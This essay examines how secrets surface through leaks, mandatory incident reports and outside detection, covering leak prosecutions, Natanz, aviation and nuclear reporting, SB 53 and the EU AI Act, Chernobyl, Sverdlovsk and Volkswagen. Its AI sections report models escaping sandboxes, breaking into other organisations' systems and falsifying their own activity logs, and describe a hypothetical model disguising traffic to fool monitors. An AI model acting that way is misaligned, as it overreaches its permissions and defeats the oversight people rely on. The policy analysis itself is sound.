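Eight people faced charges for leaking to the press during President Trump's first term, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026). In January 2026 a grand jury indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, in what the Tracker believed was the first such case of Trump's second term. In October prosecutors charged James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump dismissed in 2017, over an alleged leak ten years earlier. His lawyers maintain that he is innocent, according to the Tracker's *Former FBI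 director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). Prosecutors also charged Ian Brinksman that month, a contractor accused of passing intelligence reports to his girlfriend for her newsletter.

Adding the 11 people on Pozen's list brings the total to 22, of whom 19 were charged in 2009 or later. The true total may be higher, because this count excludes any cases from Joe Biden's presidency or from February to September 2026. Counts also differ because some include only charges under the Espionage Act. The Intercept (2019) reported that by October 2019 Trump's Justice Department had prosecuted seven people for leaks to the press, four of them under that act. Charges under the act also rose. The Knight First Amendment Institute finds that the Obama and Trump administrations charged more people under it for disclosures to the press than all earlier administrations combined.

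Agencies also reported more leaks, sending the Justice Department at least 334 reports between 2017 and September 2020, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2021). The eight people charged equal about 2.4 percent of that number. An estimate that Pozen cites for roughly 1981 to 2011 is less than 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because some of the eight cases may have begun with older reports. Pozen predicted in 2013 that criminal enforcement would stay low, and it has, relative to the number of leaks. But once an agency reports a leak, the leaker now seems much more likely to be charged than before.

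According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, no defendant has won an acquittal by arguing that the public interest justified the leak, and the United States has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked information.

### Unwilling or unable?

In *Creaky Leviathan*, the political scientist Rahul Sagar thinks Pozen mistakes something officials largely can't control for a choice. Sagar accepts that presidents benefit from plants and may tolerate pleaks. But if a president may declassify whatever he likes, plants break no law, which resolves part of the puzzle. Sagar also sees no benefit to a government in letting someone publish its surveillance methods.

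He also doesn't think real leaks hide plants very well, since an experienced observer can ask whose interests a story serves. Several commentators asked this about the drone stories and concluded that the White House was behind them. In the calculation above, someone who already thought a plant 90 percent likely would think it 91 percent likely after seeing that nobody pursued the leaker, so lax enforcement would hide almost nothing from that person.

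Sagar puts more weight on the legal, technical and political limits on enforcement. If prosecutors routinely demanded American reporters' records, leakers would go to publishers abroad. Edward Snowden gave this as his reason for taking files from the National Security Agency to the Guardian, a British newspaper. Lie detectors are an unreliable way to identify leakers. Enforcement also angers the press and much of the public. In 2012 the Associated Press published details of an al-Qaeda bomb plot although the White House had asked it not to. The Justice Department then obtained the news agency's phone records, news organisations protested, and in July 2013 the department announced tighter limits on its access to such records.

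Sagar warns in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that anonymity can also hide partisan motives. A source who claims to be exposing an abuse may be attacking a rival, and readers who don't know who the source is can't judge the motive. In 2012, Senator John McCain accused officials of leaking details of secret operations to make Obama look tough before an election.

The best way to decide between Pozen and Sagar would be to read the files on abandoned cases. Sagar's view implies that prosecutors gave up because they lacked evidence, or feared a damaging trial or a public outcry. Pozen's implies that agencies lost interest, especially when the evidence pointed to senior staff. FBI records that a journalist obtained through a 2006 request show that many investigations failed because the agency that had complained didn't cooperate. This supports Pozen, though an agency may also refuse to cooperate to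 protect other secrets. Whether agencies discipline leakers quietly is also a useful test, because doing so avoids most of the obstacles Sagar describes. Several departments appear not to have done it, which is some of Pozen's best evidence.

The cases of 2026 test Sagar's argument because some of the obstacles to prosecution have become smaller. The FBI's affidavit against Brinksman cites phone records, database logs and badge swipes, according to the Khaleej Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). In January agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone and computers. Such seizures are extremely rare (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*, 2026). If inability was the main restraint on prosecutions,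 they should now rise sharply at every rank. It is too early to tell, since investigations can take years.

So far the two contractors fit the usual pattern, in which junior people face charges even though senior people leak more. Comey was senior, but he had left government long before, so charging him did not threaten serving officials who talk to the press. Pozen therefore explains the leniency towards senior officials better, but Sagar is more convincing about junior staff, because few people in authority want to protect them and digital records have made them easier to catch.

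### Natanz: a secret with a disputed source

An official can also give a secret to an outside group, which then publishes it under its own name. At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, named Iran's underground enrichment site at Natanz and a second site at Arak. Many people have credited the group with discovering the sites, but some believe an official gave it the information about Natanz.

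*NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post by the nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk, rejects the claim that the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) discovered the enrichment plant at Natanz. In December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected the plant's existence for about a year, based on satellite images and Iran's purchases. He also reported that the United States had briefed the IAEA and given it the site's coordinates about six months before his article. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, put the briefing nearly three months before the NCRI's press conference announcing the site. The two dates differ by a few weeks, but both are earlier than the press conference.

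The evidence about where the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) got its information is much weaker. *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), the NCRI's follow-up report that December, credits the group's own research and an allied organisation's network inside Iran. John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, later said that opponents of the regime inside Iran had revealed the sites. Lewis (2007) replies in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* that Negroponte did not hold that post in 2002. Negroponte's remark is also compatible with American intelligence having known first, because he was describing how the sites became public.

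Lewis believes that someone leaked the American findings to the NCRI, which then got the details wrong. He doesn't name a leaker and infers the leak mainly from the timing. Officials told Newsweek in 2005 that the government already knew about all the group's major revelations from other sources, but even if that is true, it doesn't show that anyone passed the information to the group.

The group's mistake about Natanz is ambiguous evidence about its source. Its December report said the site would produce nuclear fuel, which is one use of enrichment but not the worrying one. Someone who passed on the full American analysis would probably have mentioned enrichment. The report also gave the project's cost in rials, the names of two building firms and the office address of a front company. Satellite images wouldn't show these details, which suggests a source inside Iran. But the group published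 the report almost four months after its press conference and said some of the information was new. A tip from a government, followed by the group's own inquiries, would fit all of this.

Outsiders could check the claim about Natanz without knowing its source. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite photographs of the site and said it was most likely a centrifuge plant. Iran confirmed this to visiting inspectors the following February.

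Whoever the source was, the NCRI's announcement suited American intelligence, which did not want to explain how it knew about Natanz. The publicity also led to intensive inspections, which private briefings had not. Several states had told the IAEA about possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s, but inspectors needed Iran's permission to enter a site.

The NCRI's record since then is mixed. Its December report named Kala Electric as a front company, and Iran admitted in 2003 that the company's Tehran workshop had made centrifuge parts. In 2015 the group claimed that Iran had another secret enrichment site, which it called Lavizan-3, under Tehran. One of its photographs, supposedly of a door at the site, had come from the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. Inspectors have never confirmed that the site exists.

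### Questions to ask of an anonymous official claim

Who gains from a story is a clue to its source. A story that helps the president may be a plant, and one that helps a department in a budget fight may be a pleak (part plant, part leak). But several parties can gain from the same story. Both the NCRI and the American government wanted pressure on Iran, so motive alone can't identify the source of the Natanz claim.

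If a story describes a meeting of six people, the information came from one of them or from someone they told. A former Pentagon official told Pozen that the list of possible sources is often short and fairly obvious. Reporters can make a White House source harder to identify by writing "administration official" instead.

The arrest of a suspected leaker suggests that the leaked information was genuine. In the Brinksman case, investigators alleged that the newsletter articles mirrored classified reports, which in effect confirmed that the articles drew on real intelligence, though real intelligence can still be wrong. An investigation doesn't prove that a leak was unauthorised, since investigators sometimes discover that the source was a senior official with permission to talk. The absence of an investigation reveals even less about whether a leak was authorised. A 1970s Senate study of 30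 leaks found that agencies had reported only three of them to the Justice Department.

Details that go beyond the official line suggest that a leak was not planted. Yemen's consent to the drone strikes was something the White House would have wanted people to know. A leaked internal estimate of civilian deaths would have been harder to explain as a plant, although a rival faction might have released it. The most useful details are those outsiders can test. The NCRI misdescribed Natanz but gave a location, and four months later anyone could look at a photograph of the site.

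## Incident reports to regulators, and how much of them is published

The law can require companies to report certain incidents by a deadline and fine those that don't. These reports usually go to a regulator first, and how much of them is published varies widely. A notice about a fault at an American nuclear power station normally appears online within days, while California keeps reports about AI incidents confidential.

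### From the event to the public record

The deadline for reporting an incident usually runs from the day the company discovers it, so a company that monitors its systems badly can report later. The company's staff alone then decide whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, and outsiders seldom hear about the events they rule out.

A vague definition of what must be reported lets a company leave out a lot. Wei and Heim write that when the rules didn't make clear which documents about defects American car makers had to hand over, some denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One later recalled cars for the faults the regulator had identified. Precise definitions can fail too. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies then didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Where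 states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

If the event qualifies for reporting, the company sends the regulator a first report and often follows it with a longer one on the cause. The regulator may investigate, warn other companies or order a repair. It may then publish the report itself, a summary, some statistics or nothing.

Reporting can be useful even if the public never reads the reports. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having anything to report.

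### The main design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries and identified seven choices a designer has to make: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who can learn the reporter's name, and what happens afterwards.

The goal of an incident reporting system shapes most of its other design choices. A system meant to help an industry learn needs people to admit mistakes, so it usually offers them confidentiality and some immunity. If the aim is to hold companies responsible, the regulator needs names and the power to punish. Few systems do both well, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer their errors. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

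Compulsory reporting generally covers serious harm, such as deaths and collisions, and produces reports that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. By one estimate, 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database come from manufacturers that have to file them. Voluntary systems are better at collecting near misses, which are far more common. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a rule limited to major harm would miss more than 99 in every 100. A rule that covered every odd event, however, could produce more reports than a small agency can handle.

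Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. Companies can also protect themselves by writing less down, so a regulator that demands detailed records may find that fewer exist.

Who receives the reports also matters. A regulator may not want many of them, since they can suggest that it has failed. An agency with no power to punish has less reason to avoid bad news, and people may trust it more.

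### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over running the system. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation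 some other way.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with finding hazards that no other source revealed. NASA publishes safety bulletins and a searchable database. Readers can learn, for example, that crews keep misreading a particular chart, but not which airline the crews worked for. Readers also can't calculate how often such errors happen, because reporting is voluntary.

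American railways copied the system with little success. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other programmes.

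### Nuclear event notices

The operator of an American nuclear power station must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about an emergency within an hour and about less urgent events within four or eight hours. For many events it must also send a written report within 60 days explaining the cause. The NRC posts the initial notices on its website under the plant's name. If the operator later shows that an event didn't need to be reported, the NRC posts the retraction as well.

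Operators have to report a seriously degraded safety barrier even if no radiation escapes. This gives the public a record of failures that came before any harm. Because reporting is compulsory, researchers can also use the reports to compare plants. However, an early notice can be wrong about the cause, and the NRC withholds information it considers sensitive for security.

In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that supplies the US Navy. In the wrong place, that much solution could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been marking its documents about the plant "official use only" since 2004, so the public didn't learn of the leak until the agency's annual report to Congress in 2007, more than a year later. In the meantime the NRC had changed the plant's licence, but it withheld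 the document that invited members of the public to request a hearing.

### Cyber incidents at listed companies

A rule that the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a company listed in the United States to publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can't delay that decision unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

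Microsoft discovered on 12 January 2024 that Russian state hackers had been reading some of its senior managers' emails since November 2023. It filed a public notice a week later, although it said the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. The main achievement of public filing is that investors, customers and rivals can all read the notice at the same time. But companies don't have to give technical details that would hinder their response, or report incidents that investors wouldn't care about.

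Criminals can also use disclosure rules to put pressure on their victims. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have robbed, had not filed a notice of the incident. The rule requiring such notices had not yet taken effect.

### The rules for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union all require frontier developers to report some incidents, although New York's duty begins only in January 2027.

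| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | Close to California's definition |
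| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
| Unreleased models | Covered if they are large enough | Uncertain | Covered if they are large enough |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
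| What the public sees | An annual summary without names; the reports are exempt from public records law | No duty to publish incident reports | An annual report from a new state office |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois among the American states that have enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires audits from 2028. Under the other state laws, officials depend largely on what developers choose to send them. An auditor who could read a developer's internal logs might find incidents that the developer had wrongly decided not to report.

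SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, any developer of such a model must report incidents. But Kodama and Chen write that the penalty applies only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company can break the rule without risking that fine.

A $1 million penalty is small for a large AI company. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. If its revenue were the same in the second half of the year, the maximum European fine would be nearly $1 billion. Regulators may never impose a fine that large, but the possibility gives a company's lawyers a much stronger reason to report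 a doubtful case than a $1 million penalty does.

European regulators should also receive more information than SB 53 requires. Under SB 53, developers must report the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers that have signed the EU code must explain the chain of events and the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents under the AI Act itself, but they can propose another way of complying.

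A company that operates in many jurisdictions may soon have to send several reports about one event. Wei and Heim warn against repeating what happened in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Different forms and deadlines make it harder to combine the data, and a company may spend the first days of an emergency on paperwork.

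### What California has received and published

Companies and members of the public can report incidents confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers can also use the portal to submit their regular summaries of risks from internal deployment.

Officials could learn about dangerous models from these summaries long before release, but Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or make public. They propose giving regulators the sensitive details and publishing redacted summaries, but the public currently sees neither. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, extends the public records exemption to the summaries officials receive and requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity,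 public safety and national security before they pass reports to other parts of government.

The public will have to rely on the office's annual report, which combines information about incidents and leaves out the companies' names. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of official reports. In August 2026 the register showed none as filed. New York's reporting duty also begins on 1 January 2027, and the EU has set no date for publishing anything comparable.

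The Californian summary may be hard to interpret even when it appears. Only a few companies train models this large, so an account of a single incident could identify the company unless officials make it very vague. A report of zero incidents could mean either that nothing serious happened or that companies had failed to report. At a hearing on 10 August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

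The hearing was about the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cyber incident at an AI company reportable. The attorney general has still announced an investigation of the attack.

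KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI had no duty to report. The first is that nobody died and the damage wasn't catastrophic. The second is that the models were in a safety evaluation, which KQED says the law expressly excludes. The second reason is weaker than KQED suggests, because Kodama and Chen describe a narrower exclusion, for evaluations designed to provoke a model into deceiving people. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, so someone could argue that they deceived their developer during a test the exclusion doesn't cover.

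The argument might still fail, because the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. It is debatable whether a break-in at one company does that. Under SB 53 the developer makes the first judgement, and if it decides not to report, officials may never know that the question arose.

The Next Web reports, citing Politico, that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger California's AI law either (*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The public learned of them because the companies announced them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

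### A model that escapes and harms nobody

Suppose a model in training gets past its network restrictions, opens an outside website without permission and harms nobody. KQED describes a similar real case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model left its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Under SB 53, the developer would have nothing to report if the model had found a connection that engineers forgot to close, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. If the model had disguised its traffic to fool the monitoring system, the deception category might apply. The exclusion for evaluations wouldn't help the developer, because the model was in training. But the developer could argue that visiting one website doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, or that a model early in its first training run hasn't yet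 used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. New York's definition is very similar, so the result there would probably be the same.

The EU rules would almost certainly not require a report, because opening a public website isn't a serious cybersecurity breach and nothing else on the list fits. Even if the model had broken into the site, the developer could rely on the AI Act's exclusion for models still in development.

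Legislators had considered broader definitions. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 both covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The behaviour had to show an increased risk of very serious harm, so our example might have fallen outside these definitions too. But neither bill required deception, and a developer would have found it harder to dismiss an escape through a forgotten connection. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

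OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack but not the model that only opened a website, since the site's security and private data were never at risk.

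One argument for leaving such events out is that models in training make huge numbers of mistakes, and an agency that received a report about each one might overlook a serious one. The nuclear rules suggest a workable compromise, because they cover serious failures of a safety barrier whether or not anyone gets hurt. An AI law could also cover any failure of the controls that keep an unreleased model off the internet, and officials could publish the reports after the developer had fixed the weakness. Developers would probably object that even a brief notice could show competitors what they were training. Removing the company's name, as in aviation, would reduce that problem, though with so few developers people might guess it.

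### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic began trading publicly on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO on record*, 2026). It now has to follow the SEC's rule on cyber incidents, as listed developers such as Alphabet and Meta already did. Anyone can read the notices filed under that rule, unlike reports under SB 53.

The SEC rule is most useful when someone attacks the developer. If thieves copied a model's weights (its trained parameters), SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The EU code would require the developer to tell the AI Office within five days, but not to tell the public. The theft would probably be material to investors, because the weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and the SEC rule would require the company to announce it within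 four business days of reaching that conclusion.

The SEC's disclosure rule is less useful when a developer's model attacks someone else, because it defines a cyber incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's own information systems or the information in them. If a model broke out of its developer's network and then reached another company's, the breakout might meet this definition, but damage to the other company alone would not. The victim might have to disclose the attack if it was a listed company, or if the attacker took its customers' personal data.

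Materiality is a further obstacle, because it depends on investors' interests and not on the danger to the public. When an outcome is uncertain, American courts weigh its probability against its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escape creates a 1 percent chance of new restrictions that would cost the developer $50 billion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

or about 0.03 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Many investors would ignore a loss of that size, even if the same escape had worried every safety researcher in the building. The harmless visit to a website would probably not be material either, unless it led the company to stop training or delay an important product.

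Securities law also forbids misleading statements to investors, and this may matter more than the cyber rule. A listed company has to publish quarterly and annual reports that describe its main risks. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that shareholders can't sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over silence alone, but they can sue if an omission makes something the company did say misleading. A developer might be liable if it warned investors that its models "could" escape control when it knew that one already had.

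Alphabet's investors made this argument successfully. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company did not disclose the flaw. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw in October, and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court let part of the case go ahead in 2021, holding that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

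A company preparing to sell shares has an even stronger reason to be candid, because buyers in the offering can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in its prospectus five weeks before Amodei explained the decision in his essay. No AI safety law required the company to tell the public about the delay, though it might have disclosed it even without the offering.

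## Detection by neighbours, scientists and independent evaluators

Leaks, incident reports and prospectuses all depend on someone with inside knowledge. Outsiders can also uncover some secrets without an insider, because a dangerous activity can leave traces they can detect, such as the buildings at Natanz, which commercial satellites photographed. Detecting a trace is often easier than explaining it, because several causes may fit and outsiders have to rule out the innocent ones without seeing the records of the government or company involved.

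### Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986, a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden detected radioactivity on workers from the morning shift. The ground outside was contaminated too. Nobody could identify the source, and managers sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to the Kyiv Post.

*Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe of Sweden's radiation protection institute, describes how Swedish scientists worked out what had happened. Readings were high along the whole east coast, so Forsmark was an unlikely source. The defence research institute analysed the fallout and concluded that it came from a reactor, not a bomb. Reactors and bombs produce different mixtures of radioactive elements. The Swedish samples contained caesium-134, for example, which builds up in reactor fuel over months, while a bomb makes hardly any. The weather service calculated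 every day where the air over Sweden had come from, and that morning's results pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Suspicion fell first on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that Sweden immediately informed its scientific attaché in Moscow and the IAEA. That evening the Soviet Union confirmed that explosions had occurred at Chernobyl during the night of 25 April, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, a history by Sweden's geological survey (SGU). The confirmation came less than three days after the explosions.

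Sweden could react so quickly because it had built about 25 monitoring stations in the late 1950s to measure fallout from weapons tests. But detection doesn't always lead to disclosure. Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986* reports that Polish scientists had abnormal readings on 27 April, a day before Sweden raised the alarm, and later said they had been afraid of causing mass hysteria. The Swedish measurements showed that a reactor somewhere to the south-east had released a lot of radioactive material, but not why it had exploded or how many people it had hurt.

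### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news came out. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt mentioned a germ accident that October and published details in early 1980. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring of 1979 and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military base with a microbiology laboratory.

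The Soviet Union said that people had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible, since anthrax was common among the region's livestock and officials really had stopped vehicles to confiscate uninspected meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, and he doubted the accident theory. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

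Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush privately in February 1992 that the epidemic came from a military accident. He said so publicly that May, 13 years after the epidemic. But he gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubt.

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published the results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers rebuilt the list of patients from a list of 68 dead that the government had used to compensate families, notes from 42 autopsies, and names on gravestones. They also interviewed survivors, and relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, to learn where each patient had been before falling ill.

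This gave them 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped where these people had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Beyond the city, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

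Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting on the morning of Monday 2 April. Airport weather records from an archive in Colorado showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings for the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after that Monday. Bad meat could hardly have produced this pattern, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April.

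Critics had two good objections. Some victims fell ill more than a month later, although doctors then thought that inhaled anthrax developed within two to six days. Experiments on monkeys, however, had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. Critics also expected far more cases close to the base than further away. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the dose in the middle of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, but the total dose across the cloud's width fell by a factor of only four because the cloud widened and reached more people.

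The map was much less useful for estimating how much had escaped. At a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres away, about 2 percent of the workers died. If that death rate corresponds to a dose of nine spores per person, the dispersion model implies a release of about 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. If each spore is assumed to be less deadly, the estimate can be 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. American weapons experts thought even this was absurdly low and argued that pounds of anthrax had escaped.

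The disagreement mattered because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, for which a gram might be enough, but bans the production of weapons. The evidence from wind and gravestones couldn't show which of these the base was doing. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that the base produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. The death toll is also uncertain. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions claims ranging from 66 to a thousand.

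### Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to persuade European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, and planned to use cars sold under strict American rules as proof. It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three of them, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), a presentation by the engineers who ran the tests.

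The engineers drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW around California between March and May 2013, with portable instruments measuring the exhaust. They used five routes through cities, along highways and up a mountain, and took the Passat to Washington State and back. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, May 2014) reported the results, identifying the cars only as A, B and C.

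On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW stayed within the limit on every route except the mountain one. Yet both Volkswagens had passed the official test in a state laboratory, where the Jetta emitted about half the limit. Its emissions on the road were therefore roughly 30 to 70 times higher than in the laboratory.

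The engineers had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars had fault codes or high mileage. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. The engineers had also tested the Passat with the portable and laboratory instruments together to check that the two agreed. But a difference between road and laboratory emissions doesn't prove fraud, and Thompson and colleagues didn't allege any. They warned that their conclusions applied only to these three vehicles.

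On the day he heard of the study, a Volkswagen manager wrote in an email quoted by the trade publication Automotive Fleet, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but regulators kept investigating. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California officials that software in the cars turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official test. The public learned of this on 18 September from the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The notice covered about 482,000 cars sold since 2008.

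The lag was therefore about seven years from the first sales, but only 16 months from the published study. The outsiders found the anomaly, but regulators established the cause because they could demand an explanation. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to charges that included destroying documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

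### What outsiders can detect of an AI developer

An AI model that breaks into another organisation's computers leaves traces in that organisation's logs, and the victim may notice them, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. This works only if somebody checks the logs. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, and that the incidents had at first gone undetected. The victim may also be unable to tell from the logs who the intruder was, since a model can use the same tools and rented servers as a human hacker.

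Data centres are harder to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and planning documents may give the size of the power supply. From the power, outsiders can estimate the most computing that a developer could have done there. Suppose, in round numbers, that a site draws 100 megawatts, that each chip with its share of the cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site could perform

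(100,000 ÷ 1.4) × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations

This is more than twice the amount of training at which SB 53 starts to apply to a model. But the developer may have spent the time serving customers or training many small models, and the electricity use would look much the same. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the size of any training run and doesn't establish that one took place.

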